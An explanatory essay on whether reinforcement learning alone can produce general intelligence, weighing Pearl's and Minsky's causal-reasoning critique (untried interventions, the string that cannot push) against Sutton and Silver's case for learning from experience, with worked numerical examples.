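# Can reinforcement learning reach general intelligence? The argument from interventions never performed

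## Learning from reward, induction, and three kinds of causal question

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a system acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward that depends on the results, and changes its behaviour to earn more reward. Engineers have used it to train programs that play board games and video games and, more recently, to train language models to solve problems in mathematics and code. People disagree about whether it could ever lead to general intelligence. Critics hold that the rewards for actions a system has taken do not determine what would follow from actions it has never taken, however long the training goes on. Defenders reply that the system can try the missing action, read about it, or generalise to it from similar actions. To follow the dispute, one needs to know how RL works, what philosophers mean by the problem of induction,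 and how causality researchers distinguish between seeing something happen and making it happen.

### The reinforcement learning loop

*Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy's (2024) overview of the field, describes training as a repeating cycle. The system, called an agent, observes its environment, and a rule called the policy maps what it has observed to an action. The environment then returns a new observation and a reward, which a learning algorithm uses to adjust the policy. The aim is to maximize the expected sum of rewards, so a good policy may select an action with a low immediate reward if it is expected to lead to higher rewards later.

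Suppose an agent faces a machine with two levers. The left lever gives 4 points per pull and the right lever gives 6, but the agent doesn't know this at first. It keeps an estimate of each lever's reward, starting at zero, and after every pull moves that lever's estimate halfway towards the reward it received. If it happens to pull the left lever first, the left estimate rises to 2. If its policy is always to pull the lever with the higher estimate, it will then pull the left lever for ever. The left estimate will climb to 3, then 3.5, and on towards 4, while the right estimate stays at zero, which is only the starting value the programmer chose.

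The remedy is exploration, which means trying actions whose results the agent does not yet know, to learn from them. A simple rule called ε-greedy picks an action at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the one with the highest current estimate. With two levers and ε at 0.1, the agent pulls the lower-rated lever on 5% of its turns, since half of the random picks land on the higher-rated one. Here, two such pulls raise the right lever's estimate from 0 to 3 and then to 4.5, which is more than the left lever's can ever reach, so the policy switches.

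Murphy compares this rule with Boltzmann exploration, under which the probability of an action grows with its estimated reward. When the estimates are 4.9 and 5.1, the Boltzmann rule (at a standard setting) picks the lower-rated action 45% of the time. When they are 1 and 9, it almost never does, so if the low estimate is wrong, the agent may take a very long time to discover the mistake. Other methods add a bonus for actions the agent has rarely tried. Under all of these rules, the agent explores only the actions the designer has made available.

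### World models, and where the experience comes from

The agent in the example stores how much reward each lever has given and has no description of the machine. Model-free methods like this one learn the values of actions, or the policy itself, directly from experience. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines model-based methods as having two stages, in which they first use the data to estimate how the environment responds to each action and then plan with that estimate. The estimate is called a world model. Model-free methods can need a great many interactions to find a good policy, which is a serious drawback where each interaction is expensive. A world model lets an agent evaluate a sequence of steps that it has never carried out in that order, although the result is only as good as the model's prediction for each step.

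In online learning, the agent learns from its own actions as it takes them. In offline learning, it learns from a fixed record, usually of another agent's actions, and cannot add to it. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes these as two settings, in either of which researchers can use model-free or model-based algorithms. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) gives an example of offline data, the recorded games of Go masters from which the Go program AlphaGo learned in its first phase of training. If the record contains no pull of the right lever, an offline learner cannot try the lever the way the ε-greedy agent did. It has to infer the lever's worth from something else or leave it undetermined.

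### How language models learn

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing. Pretraining is not RL, because the text already exists and the model's guesses don't change it. RL comes afterwards. In RL with verifiable rewards, the model writes answers to problems and a program checks them, for instance by comparing a final number with the known solution or by running tests on code. *DéjàQ* (2026) describes this process in RL terms. Each token (the small unit of text that a model writes) is an action, the text so far is the situation in which the model acts, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with a penalty for drifting far from a reference version of the model. The training is typically online, as *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) notes, so the model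 learns from answers it has just written.

In one common algorithm, the model makes several attempts at the same problem, and training compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average reward is 0.25, and training makes the two successful answers more likely and the other six less likely. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the policy does not change. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls RL with verifiable rewards the dominant way to train reasoning models after pretraining, and says this failure is particularly severe in domains the model has not been exposed to. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also says the main difficulty is exploration, since correct answers may be rare among the many a model could write. It says the method works only where a checker can verify the output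 objectively, so developers still need human judgements for tasks where quality is a matter of opinion.

### The problem of induction

Induction is inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. In 1748 the Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, asked what supports such inferences. The bread a person has eaten so far was nourishing, but its colour and texture do not reveal why, and it does not follow that another similar-looking loaf must be nourishing too. Hume wrote that past experience gives direct and certain information "of those precise objects only" that a person has observed.

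In the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *The Problem of Induction*, Henderson reconstructs the argument as a dilemma. To get from the old loaves to the new one, we need a principle that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Pure reasoning cannot prove that principle, because nature could change its course without contradiction. Experience cannot prove it either, because every argument from experience to the unobserved already relies on it. Hume thought that custom, rather than reasoning, leads people to make such inferences, and he did not conclude that they should stop.

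Immanuel Kant answered Hume by holding that the concept of cause is a precondition of experience. Other philosophers have tried to show by pure reasoning that inductive conclusions are at least probable, and many accept that the problem of induction has no solution. The debate about RL depends only on the point that observed cases do not by themselves entail anything about unobserved ones.

Two more of Hume's examples bear on actions that nobody has tried. Hume wrote that Adam could see that water was clear and flowed, but could not have told from this that he could drown in it. Inspecting an entirely new object does not reveal its effects. Even among familiar things, similarity is not a simple guide, since eggs look very much alike but no one expects them all to taste the same. A learner that extends its experience to new cases therefore needs a way to decide which similarities matter.

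RL is inductive even though an exploring agent produces its own cases instead of waiting for them. When the agent pulls a lever, the result is a record of that pull at that time. The policy applies to later pulls, perhaps in situations the agent has not met before, and Hume asked about this step from recorded cases to later ones. The agent's choice of actions changes which cases enter the record, but the record still entails nothing about cases outside it. The same is true of a scientist who runs experiments, and of human beings in general, who were Hume's subject.

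### Seeing, doing and imagining

Acting supplies evidence that watching often cannot. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) give the example of umbrellas in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*. We can infer rain from open umbrellas, but closing them does not stop the rain. Causality researchers mark this difference with notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. P(rain | umbrellas open) is the probability of rain given that we see open umbrellas, whereas P(rain | do(umbrellas open)) is the probability of rain given that we open them ourselves. Setting a variable in this way is called an intervention.

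Computing the result of an intervention without carrying it out requires a causal model, a description of which variables determine which others, and how. In its most common form, the model has a rule for each variable that determines its value from the values of its causes, some of which may be hidden. An intervention replaces one variable's rule with a chosen value and leaves every other rule unchanged.

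Pearl's causal hierarchy sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, associate these levels with seeing, doing and imagining. Schulte and Poupart use a numerical example to show how much the answers can differ between levels. A player is close to the goal. He and the opposing goalkeeper each have a one-half chance of being fit. The player shoots if and only if he is fit and close. A shot goes in only if the player is fit and the goalkeeper is not. The coach knows these rules but cannot see who is fit.

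| Level | The coach's question | Chance of a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | He is taking a shot. Will he score? | 1/2 |
| Doing | If I make him shoot, will he score? | 1/4 |
| Imagining | He did not shoot. Would he have scored if he had? | 0 |

Only a fit player shoots of his own accord, so when the coach sees a shot, whether it scores depends only on the goalkeeper, and the chance is one half. An order to shoot breaks the link between fitness and shooting, so the player may be unfit and the chance falls to one half of one half, or one quarter. In the last row, the player was close and did not shoot, so the coach infers that he was unfit and could not have scored. The coach reaches this answer in three steps: he uses what happened to update his beliefs about the hidden circumstances, supposes a different action, and works out the result with those circumstances held fixed.

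The player's fitness is a confounder, an unobserved common cause of an action and its outcome. A coach who relied only on a record of shots and goals would expect his orders to produce twice as many goals as they would. The player avoids this error because he can feel whether he is fit. When he is fit, a shot has a one-half chance of scoring whether we observe it or bring it about. Offline learners are often in the coach's position, since the record may omit something that influenced the agent who made it. A later section examines several theorems about how far data from one level can answer questions at a higher level.

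### Untried interventions and hindsight

Writers on RL use "counterfactual" for different kinds of questions. Schölkopf and colleagues note that practitioners may apply it to the estimated value of taking an action in a given state, although such values are closer to the results of interventions, which is why an agent can estimate them from data. The argument about RL and general intelligence requires distinguishing these kinds of questions more sharply.

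An intervention is untried if the learner has no recorded result for that kind of action. Pulling the right lever was untried until the agent first did it. Pushing on a string, an example the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky made familiar, is untried for a learner that has only ever pulled. A trial can settle what such an action does, at least as far as experience settles anything. Whether the learner can make the trial, and what it would have to give up to do so, are practical questions.

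A hindsight counterfactual is a question about what would have happened in a particular past case, whose outcome we know, if the action had been different. Schölkopf and colleagues use the example of heart failure. We can investigate whether exercise lowers the risk by persuading patients to exercise and following them. But we can't find out this way whether a particular patient who has already had heart failure would have avoided it if he had started exercising a year earlier. He cannot live that year again, and other patients differ from him in ways that nobody has measured. Unless the past case took place in a simulator that can restore every hidden detail, we can't settle the question by repeating the case. We can only answer it with a causal model, and the answer then depends on the model's assumptions.

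Knowing the outcome changes the answer. Suppose that a fit player close to the goal passes for once, and his team scores a moment later. Before the goal, the chance that his own shot would have gone in was one half. We can infer from the goal that the goalkeeper is unfit, so the chance is now 1. Schulte and Poupart show that hindsight questions like this can require a causal model even when the agent learns online from its own actions.

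They contrast hindsight questions with "what-if" questions, which concern what a different action would bring, regardless of the actual outcome. Under the conditions they set out, an online learner can answer what-if questions from the observed frequencies of past results, provided those results exist. A player who has taken many shots can use them to judge what a shot would have been worth when he passed, but for a player who has never taken one, the shot is an untried intervention. A proof that RL cannot answer hindsight questions would therefore not show that it cannot discover what an untried action does, and an agent that learns quickly from trials may still be unable to explain a single past accident.

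### What "general intelligence" means

General intelligence here means the ability to learn and perform about the range of cognitive tasks that people can, including unfamiliar ones. Other definitions are based on whether a system can do most of the paid jobs that people do, or on how efficiently it learns a skill that is new to it. The definition affects how much untried interventions matter. A Go program never needs a move outside the rules of Go, so its training can include every kind of action it will ever take. A system that has to perform a known list of jobs might come close to this if its training covered those jobs thoroughly. If the standard includes unfamiliar tasks, the system will sooner or later have to choose among actions it has never tried.

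## The case against: pulling a string teaches nothing about pushing it

Critics of RL hold that it gives a system no sound basis for choosing among actions it has never tried. For example, a string can be used to pull a toy across a table but not to push it back, and a learner that has only ever pulled has no evidence of this. The argument comes mainly from Pearl, who did not use the string example. That example comes from Minsky, who used it for another purpose.

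### What Minsky said

In *Commonsense-Based Interfaces*, Minsky (2000) wrote that any child who hears the word "string" knows dozens of things about string, for example that you can pull an object with it but not push one, that you shouldn't eat it, and that its owner will be annoyed if you steal it. Programs of the time had no such knowledge. One could play chess and another could design a bridge, but each could do only the job it was written for.

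*Part VI. Common Sense* (Minsky, 2005), a draft of chapter 6 of his book *The Emotion Machine*, has a similar list. If we hear that someone tied a package with string, we may think at once that strings pull but don't push, that loose strings tangle, and that strings break under too much tension. Minsky wrote that every normal child learns millions of such facts. He argued that programs were weak partly because programmers usually gave each one only the knowledge they thought it would need.

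Minsky called the string his favourite example in *You can pull something with a string, but not push it*, a clip from a January 2011 interview with the television producer Christopher Sykes. In 1961, he said, a student named James Slagle had written a program that did integration as well as a good college student. But he said no system in 2011 understood enough about the real world to know about string, or to know that people take an umbrella out in the rain but not when they go swimming.

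In another clip, *Why can't machines do things that babies can?*, Minsky explained the string's behaviour. A taut string cannot get longer, so when you pull it, either the object follows or the string breaks. When you push it, the string can curl up, and pushing a loop takes no force. Someone with this small causal model can work out what a push would do without trying it, and that a string frozen stiff would push quite well.

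Minsky did not think machines were incapable of learning this. In the 2000 article he argued that computers remained limited because people had learned only certain ways to program them, not because they lacked some quality that only brains have. He proposed building a large store of common-sense knowledge and giving programs several ways to represent each part of it. He doubted that a program could collect this knowledge from the web, partly because much of it had seemed too obvious for people to write down. None of this concerns reward, or the difference between actions a learner has tried and actions it hasn't. The reading of the string as an argument about untried interventions came later, and it is unclear who first proposed it.

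### A rod, a string and a million pulls

The later reading is easiest to assess with a numerical example. Suppose a robot holds one end of a long thin object, and the other end is hooked to a block. The robot considers it equally likely that the object is a rigid rod or a taut string. It has only ever pulled the object, and after each pull it records how far the block moved.

A 5 cm pull should move the block 5 cm whether the robot is pulling a string or a rod. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs from evidence, multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. For every pull the two probabilities are equal, however noisy the measurement, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. A robot that starts with even odds still has even odds after a million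 pulls, and one that starts with odds of nine to one in favor of a rod keeps those odds too.

Now let the robot push once, by 5 cm. A rod would move the block 5 cm and a string would move it 0 cm. Suppose the measurement has Gaussian noise (random error that follows a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1 cm. If the robot measures a movement of y cm, the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio in favour of the string is

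((y − 5)² − y²) / 2 = 12.5 − 5y.

If the object is a string, y averages 0 and the logarithm averages 12.5, which corresponds to odds of e^12.5, or about 270,000 to 1, in favour of the string. An unlucky reading of 1 cm would still give about 1,800 to 1. Only a reading above 2.5 cm would favour the rod, and noise would produce one in about 1 push out of 160. A single push gives more evidence than any number of pulls because the two hypotheses predict different results only for pushes.

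The example depends on what the robot records. With a camera, it might see the string sag whenever it stopped pulling. If the string began with 2 cm of slack, a 5 cm pull would move the block only 3 cm, which would be evidence against a rod even if the robot never pushed. So a learner may get evidence about an untried action from actions it has tried, if it measures something that differs between the hypotheses. The critic's case applies when nothing the learner measures differs between them.

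For an RL system, the gap matters when the task changes. Suppose the robot was rewarded for bringing the block closer. A million trials may have made it very good at this. It then has to move the block to the far side of the table. It should push if it is holding a rod, but walk round and pull from the other side if it is holding a string. Its training never rewarded it for distinguishing a rod from a string, so its choice will depend on whatever expectations it had before the first pull or on how its policy extends to the new task.

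### Pearl on what learning machines lack

Pearl (2018) made a similar argument from the study of cause and effect in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*. He argued that machine learning systems worked almost entirely by fitting statistical patterns and therefore could not be the basis of human-level AI. Eagles acquired their good vision over millions of years of natural selection, while people built eyeglasses and telescopes in barely a thousand. Pearl attributed the difference to a mental representation of the environment that people could alter in imagination to predict the effects of their actions. He wrote that no learning machine then in operation could answer such questions about interventions it had not encountered, such as a ban on cigarettes.

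He explained this with the causal hierarchy, in which answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. A shop's sales records do not show what would happen if it doubled its prices, because customers may react differently than they did when prices rose before. A system that optimizes a property of the observed data, without reference to anything outside them, stays at the level of seeing, whichever property it optimizes. This would apply to an offline RL system, unless the agent that produced its data chose its actions at random, as in an experiment.

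The rule that one cannot answer questions about doing from seeing alone does not apply to an agent that acts for itself. Pearl noted in the same paper that children learn the effects of interventions by playing with things, and that AI planners learn them by exercising "their designated sets of actions". An online RL agent therefore has information at the level of doing, at least for the actions it has tried. If there is an obstacle, it lies in the difference between those actions and the ones the agent hasn't tried.

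Pearl's remedy was a causal model, and a small calculation shows what one can do. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are severely ill. Half of all the patients take a drug, and because doctors give it mainly to the sickest, 80% of those who take it are severe cases, against 20% of those who don't. Among patients on the drug, 90% of mild cases and 50% of severe cases recover. Without it, the figures are 80% and 30%. Overall, 58% of those who took the drug recovered, against 70% of those who did not, so the drug looks harmful. If severity is the only common cause of treatment and recovery, we can correct for it:

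P(recovery | do(drug)) = Σ P(recovery | drug, severity) × P(severity).

The sum is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50%, or 70%. The same calculation without the drug gives 55%, so we can conclude without a trial that the drug helps. This answer depends entirely on the assumption about common causes, which, as Pearl pointed out, the data cannot test in a case like this.

Every recovery rate in that sum comes from patients who took the drug. If nobody had ever taken it, there would be nothing to put into the formula, even for someone who knew exactly which variables affect which. A robot that has never pushed has the same problem. It needs the rule by which the object transmits movement, such as Minsky's account of why string curls up. A diagram showing that the robot's hand affects the block would not help, because the diagram is the same for a rod and a string. For untried actions, then, the causal model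 Pearl demands has to contain knowledge of mechanisms, which is harder to get than a diagram.

In the interview *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (Mackenzie, 2023), Dana Mackenzie asked Pearl whether RL lets a machine reach the second level of the hierarchy by giving it data on interventions. Pearl agreed, but placed RL at "level one and three-fourths". He said a program can learn from many games of chess that one move is more likely to lead to checkmate than another, but it cannot infer from this anything about a third move it hasn't tried. It also cannot work out the combined effect of two interventions from the effect of each alone, because that would require a causal model.

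An untried action can be two familiar actions performed together, which makes the problem much larger. Suppose two switches control a lamp, and flipping either one alone turns it on. Flipping both leaves the lamp off in staircase wiring but turns it on in parallel wiring, where either switch can complete the circuit. A learner that flips only one switch at a time can't tell which wiring it has, however often it repeats the flips. With 20 switches there are 20 single flips but more than a million possible settings, so a learner that has tried every switch on its own has tried almost none of the combinations.

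In January 2026, Pearl said on a podcast with the writer Sam Harris that language models face mathematical limits that scaling up cannot cross (*AI and the New Face of Antisemitism*, Harris, 2026). He cited two, that correlations alone do not yield causes and that information about interventions does not yield answers about what would have happened in a past case. He also said that language models summarize models of the world that people have already written down, instead of discovering such models from data. What they learn about a medical treatment, for instance, comes from doctors' interpretations of hospital data. He had already conceded to Mackenzie, however, that text can contain causal information.

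These limits are weaker objections to RL than they may seem. The first does not apply to an online RL agent, because the agent acts, and the second concerns hindsight counterfactuals rather than untried actions. Pearl's remark to Mackenzie about the third move is more relevant, but it was a brief interview comment and he offered no proof of it there.

Pearl thinks machines could achieve general intelligence. Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018) reported that he expected causal reasoning could give them human-level intelligence. He told Harris that he saw no theoretical obstacle to a machine species that dominates ours. He also said, as defenders of RL could, that any intelligent system has to explore, just as a baby in a crib plays with its toys to find out why one makes a noise and another doesn't.

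### The argument in premises

Minsky's example and Pearl's remarks together suggest the following argument, though neither stated it in this form. The right-hand column lists the later sections that test each premise.

| | Premise | Tested in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The results of the actions a learner has tried leave open what some other actions would do. | What the theorems rule out, and what they leave open |
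| 2 | The learner cannot try all of the other actions that matter. | The case for experience; Whether the needed experience can be gathered |
| 3 | RL, even after pretraining on text, does not give the learner assumptions that reliably predict the actions it cannot try. | The case for scale; What trained systems do with interventions they never made; Whether causal understanding must be built in or can be learned |
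| 4 | A generally intelligent system must often choose well among actions that it has not tried and cannot try first. | Follows if general intelligence includes unfamiliar tasks |

*Conclusion: RL, however long it continues, does not by itself produce general intelligence.*

Most of the disagreement is about the premise that RL supplies no reliable assumptions, and the phrase "cannot infer" is ambiguous. When Pearl says that a program cannot infer anything about a third move, he could mean that its past results do not entail the answer. The rod and the string show that past results can fail to do so, and Hume's argument about induction implies that they quite generally do. But Pearl could also mean that the program's prediction will be no better than a guess, which doesn't follow from the first reading. Suppose the robot's designers had given it a strong expectation that long thin objects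 buckle when pushed. It would be right about the string, although none of its pulls supported the expectation. Whether training gives real systems useful expectations of this kind depends on those systems, and we cannot settle it by proving what their data entail.

If the argument required certainty, it would rule out human intelligence along with RL, because Hume's problem applies equally to people. It needs a weaker standard of reliability, one that people meet and RL systems don't, and it is not obvious how high that standard is. In another recorded interview, Minsky said that everyone knows about string, but that people often fail to learn equally elementary facts of physics from experience. His example was that a very long stick is easier to balance than a short one, because it falls so slowly that you have time to walk after it.

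People also dispute whether ordinary learning could produce a causal model. *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind*, a forum post responding to the Mackenzie interview, argues that it could, because one can rewrite a causal model as a more complicated ordinary statistical model. A sufficiently powerful learner whose data include actions and their outcomes should therefore be able to acquire it. Pearl told Mackenzie that people are born with a causal model, or a template for one, and update it with new information.

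The words "by itself" make the conclusion weaker than it may sound. It would still be true if engineers added a causal model to an RL system and the combination became generally intelligent. This fits the view of Pearl, who wants such models added, but the argument doesn't support critics who think RL has no part to play in general intelligence.

### Chess programs and the third move

An obvious objection to Pearl's chess example is that chess programs routinely evaluate moves they have never played. White has 20 possible first moves and Black has 20 replies, so there are 400 possible sequences after one move each. Games soon reach positions the program has never encountered, where every available move is untried. The program can still work out exactly where the pieces would stand after each move because it has the rules. It looks further ahead in the same way, then scores the positions it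 reaches with a function it may have learned from quite different positions. Some programs start without the rules and learn from play to predict what a move will lead to.

So Pearl's remark is false as a claim about chess programs in general, but true of a learner like the lever-pulling agent, which keeps a separate estimate for each action.

Pearl can reasonably reply, however, that the rules of chess are themselves a causal model. They determine what every legal move changes on the board and what it leaves unchanged, even in sequences that nobody has played. A program that uses them has the kind of model he said it would need. Granting the objection makes his claim conditional: an RL system can predict the result of an untried action if it has a model that covers the action, but a model learned from the results of other actions is not guaranteed to cover it. This is no longer a claim about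 RL as such, because model-based RL uses models of this sort. It leaves open where the model comes from when nobody supplies the rules, and how far beyond the training data it stays accurate.

Chess is a favourable case on both counts. The rules are known and fixed, and an untried move is a new arrangement of familiar parts. A knight moves the same way in every position, so a program that has learned from many knight moves can predict the next one. But if someone adds a new piece to the board, the record of old games is consistent with any rule for how it moves, so either someone has to tell the program the rule or the program has to experiment. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* describes an argument by the computer scientist Julian Togelius and his colleagues that systems which play one game at a superhuman level can break down after even small variations in its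 design.

The robot's results do not show where the familiar kind of action ends, even if a push seems like the new piece and a slightly longer pull seems like one more knight move. Minsky's 2005 list included the fact that a string breaks under too much tension, so a steel rod and a string also behave differently under a hard enough pull. A robot that had only pulled gently might expect both to hold under a hard pull, but the string would break.

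## The case for experience: an agent that acts can try the missing action

Defenders of RL reply to critics that a robot that has only ever pulled should try pushing and see what happens. The researchers most closely associated with this view are Richard Sutton, who pioneered RL and won the 2024 Turing Award, and David Silver, who led the development of AlphaGo. They hold that an agent learning from the results of its own actions could acquire most or all of the abilities we associate with intelligence, including the ability to run experiments. They also doubt that systems trained mainly on human writing can get as far.

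### The hypothesis that reward is enough

Silver, Singh and colleagues, including Sutton, proposed in *Reward is enough* (2021) that intelligence and its associated abilities all serve to maximize reward. Researchers had usually given each ability its own goal, such as labelling objects correctly for perception. Silver and his co-authors argued that pursuing a single simple goal would require all of these abilities if the environment was rich enough.

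The main example in "Reward Is Enough" is a squirrel whose only goal is to avoid hunger. It has to recognize good nuts, control its body to collect them, plan where to store them, remember the places, and mislead rivals who might steal them. A squirrel without one of these abilities would presumably go hungry more often. Similarly, a robot rewarded only for the cleanliness of a kitchen would have to recognize dirty utensils, handle them, and understand enough conversation to predict the next mess.

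They then apply this reasoning to several abilities. Language is useful because an agent that understands a warning avoids harm, and one that can negotiate for food eats better. Generalization is useful because a fruit-eating animal may meet a new tree every day, and may also have to cope with an injury or a drought. Perception includes physical experiments, such as hitting a nut with a rock to see if it breaks.

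The hypothesis leaves room for innate knowledge. A newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn about lions. Evolution supplies such knowledge to animals, and designers can supply it to machines, but neither can cover every situation. An early human born in the Arctic would have needed to know about polar bears and ice, while one born in Africa would have needed to know about lions and mud. So in rich environments, an agent has to learn most of what it needs to know.

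The case for experience depends on two claims. The first is that if getting the maximum reward in some environment requires a certain ability, then any agent that gets the maximum reward has that ability. This is close to true by definition. The second, bolder claim is that an agent learning by trial and error would in practice do well enough to need these abilities. Silver and colleagues call this a conjecture. They offer no guarantee about how much experience the agent would need, and they note that one can construct environments in which learning fails.

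Their best evidence is AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned by playing against itself. Its reward was 0 until the end of a game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. From this it learned new opening sequences and how to balance attack and defence, which earlier researchers had struggled to combine in one program. They acknowledge that such games are far narrower than the natural world.

### Why an agent would push the string

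This gives defenders a reply to the string example. A learner with a fixed record of pulls cannot do better than even odds at telling a rod from a string, but an agent that acts can also try pushing. It may have a reason to push even if nobody rewards it for curiosity.

Suppose the robot now has to return the block to the far side of the table. Walking round and pulling from there always works and takes 4 points of effort. Pushing takes 1 point but works only if the object is a rod. If the robot pushes first, it uses 1 point with a rod and 5 points with a string, since it then has to walk round as well. If a rod and a string are equally likely, the average is 3 points, which is less than 4, so the robot should push first.

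If it has n blocks to return with the same object, pushing first costs n points in total with a rod and 1 + 4n with a string, while walking round every time costs 4n. Pushing first is therefore better on average whenever the probability p that the object is a rod satisfies

p > 1 / (1 + 3n).

The threshold is 25% for one block but about 0.3% for 100 blocks, so with 100 blocks the robot should test the object even if it is almost sure that the push will fail. The longer an agent expects to use an answer, the more effort it can justify putting into finding it.

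The robot can learn to test without doing this calculation. Suppose it trains on thousands of objects, half of them rods and half strings, and can't tell them apart by looking. A policy of always walking round loses 4 points per block, while one of pushing once, and walking round if the block stays put, loses 3. Training will therefore favour the policy that tests, provided exploration finds it. If the robot later picks up a hose or a chain, it may test that too. It would then have learned how to find out what untried actions do, without needing its past results to determine the answer.

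The example also shows two weaknesses in this reply. If the robot lost only half a point by walking round, it would have no reason to push, and it could move blocks for years without learning anything about string. Reward leads an agent to learn something only when knowing it brings more reward. Also, some actions, unlike the robot's push, are too expensive or dangerous to try even once.

### Why Silver and Sutton doubt human data

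Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argued that AI was about to depend much more on this kind of learning. They acknowledged that language models are more general than game-playing RL systems ever were. But they thought developers would soon use up the human text that could still improve a strong model, and that human text by definition lacks new theorems and technologies. They pointed to AlphaProof, a program that writes formal mathematical proofs. It started from about 100,000 human proofs, generated another 100 million through RL with a proof-checking system, and later reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

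Silver and Sutton envisage agents that would learn over months or years, whereas a language model typically starts each conversation afresh. These agents would act through computers and laboratory instruments as well as text, and their rewards would come from measured results. Silver and Sutton give the example of a cake. If an expert scores a recipe before anyone bakes it, the agent can never discover a good recipe that the expert underrates. The reward reflects how the cake turned out when it comes from the people who ate it.

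Human text also contains human mistakes. An agent trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical event by spirits, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond these ideas by making hypotheses and running experiments. Silver and Sutton wrote that without such contact with the world, an agent becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". A model can learn from text that string doesn't push, because Minsky and others wrote it down. If nobody has described a material, or everyone has described it wrongly, the model would need to do the experiment or have some other basis for its prediction.

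Pearl also criticized language models for relying on what people had already worked out. Silver and Sutton want agents to have a world model, which resembles the causal model that Pearl asks for. A health assistant with such a model could, for example, predict how a user's sleep would change after it recommended a gym. Unlike Pearl, Silver and Sutton expect the agent to learn the model and to keep correcting it as its predictions fail.

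Their objection applies most clearly to training on human text alone. They see recent RL on mathematics and code as the start of the change they want, so they have no reason to reject a language model merely because it started with pretraining. Sutton has since taken a stricter position.

### The big world hypothesis and Oak Lab

After interviewing Richard Sutton in September 2025, Dwarkesh Patel summarized Sutton's position in *Richard Sutton* (Dwarkesh Podcast). By Patel's account, Sutton thinks language models cannot learn on the job, so AI will need a new architecture that learns continually, however far developers scale the current models. The new architecture would make a separate training phase unnecessary.

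Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build such agents. They explained their reasoning in a 2026 conversation, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains many other agents. An agent's knowledge is therefore a rough approximation, which it has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. Developers normally freeze a language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, before people use it.

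For the same reason, Sutton called it "a big mistake" to rely on synthetic data, which is training data that people generate with programs. A small program can only generate a small world. Javed gave the example of a drone that navigates by echoes, like a bat. Experts would have to work out how such a drone should fly before they could write a program that generated useful data for it, whereas the drone could learn by flying. Sonya Huang, one of the interviewers, objected that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation. Javed replied that their engineers have to keep correcting the simulator when it differs from the road. He would prefer the agent to learn its own simulator and correct it from experience.

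Frozen weights matter less in the string example than this suggests. Javed accepted that a language model's state changes with the text it is given. A frozen model controlling the robot could push once, read that the block had not moved, and walk round for the rest of the session. The result would stay in the model's context but would not change its weights, so a new session would start without it unless someone had saved a note.

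Updating the weights after every experience is difficult because adjusting a network to one new example can damage much of what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton thinks this can be solved. He would give each weight its own learning rate, so that most weights barely change. He would also keep adding new units with random weights, because ordinary training gradually reduces the variety that a network starts with. He and colleagues have published an algorithm for adding units this way, called continual backprop. The combined system is still a plan, and Javed expects early versions to perform worse than current models.

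In the exchange that matters most for the argument about untried actions, another interviewer, Alfred Lin, said that engineers have to think through whether a rocket will fly before they launch it, so they can't learn this from the launch. Sutton agreed that an agent must be able to plan and imagine. He added that no system in the field had learned a model and then planned with it. That is too strong, because the game programs that start without the rules do this. Javed narrowed the claim to models built on abstractions the system has discovered for itself.

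Engineers can test a rocket engine on the ground, but to predict how the whole rocket will behave from tests of its parts, they need a model of how the parts work together, as with the two switches and the lamp. When an action has to succeed the first time, the agent can't rely on trying it to learn what it does. Sutton's position then depends on a learned model being accurate for an action outside the agent's experience, which Pearl doubted.

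### Silver's company

Silver has also started a company, Ineffable Intelligence, based in London. Fortune (2026) reports that he left Google DeepMind and became a director of the company in January 2026. The Sequoia investors who interviewed Sutton also back Silver. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin describe his aim as a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge through its own experience, without pretraining or imitation. Investors valued the company at $5.1 billion in April 2026, when it had no product, revenue or public roadmap, according to The Next Web's *Sequoia and Nvidia back AlphaGo creator David Silver’s Ineffable Intelligence*. The valuation shows investors' confidence in Silver, but it is not evidence that the method works.

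Huang and Lin also write that the agent will learn "in a world built to teach it". This is hard to reconcile with Sutton's objection to worlds that people build. An agent that tries the missing action in a built world learns only what the action does in that world. If the builders forgot that string curls up, the agent could push simulated strings a million times and learn that they behave like rods.

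### Should reward come before text?

*General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (Han, Pari and colleagues at MIT and Harvard, 2025) makes the related argument that learning to predict text ties a model's reasoning to superficial patterns. From examples such as "5+3=8" and "2+1=3", a model can learn that an equals sign follows the second number without learning to add. RL then starts from these patterns, and the usual penalty for moving away from the pretrained model keeps exploration close to human examples.

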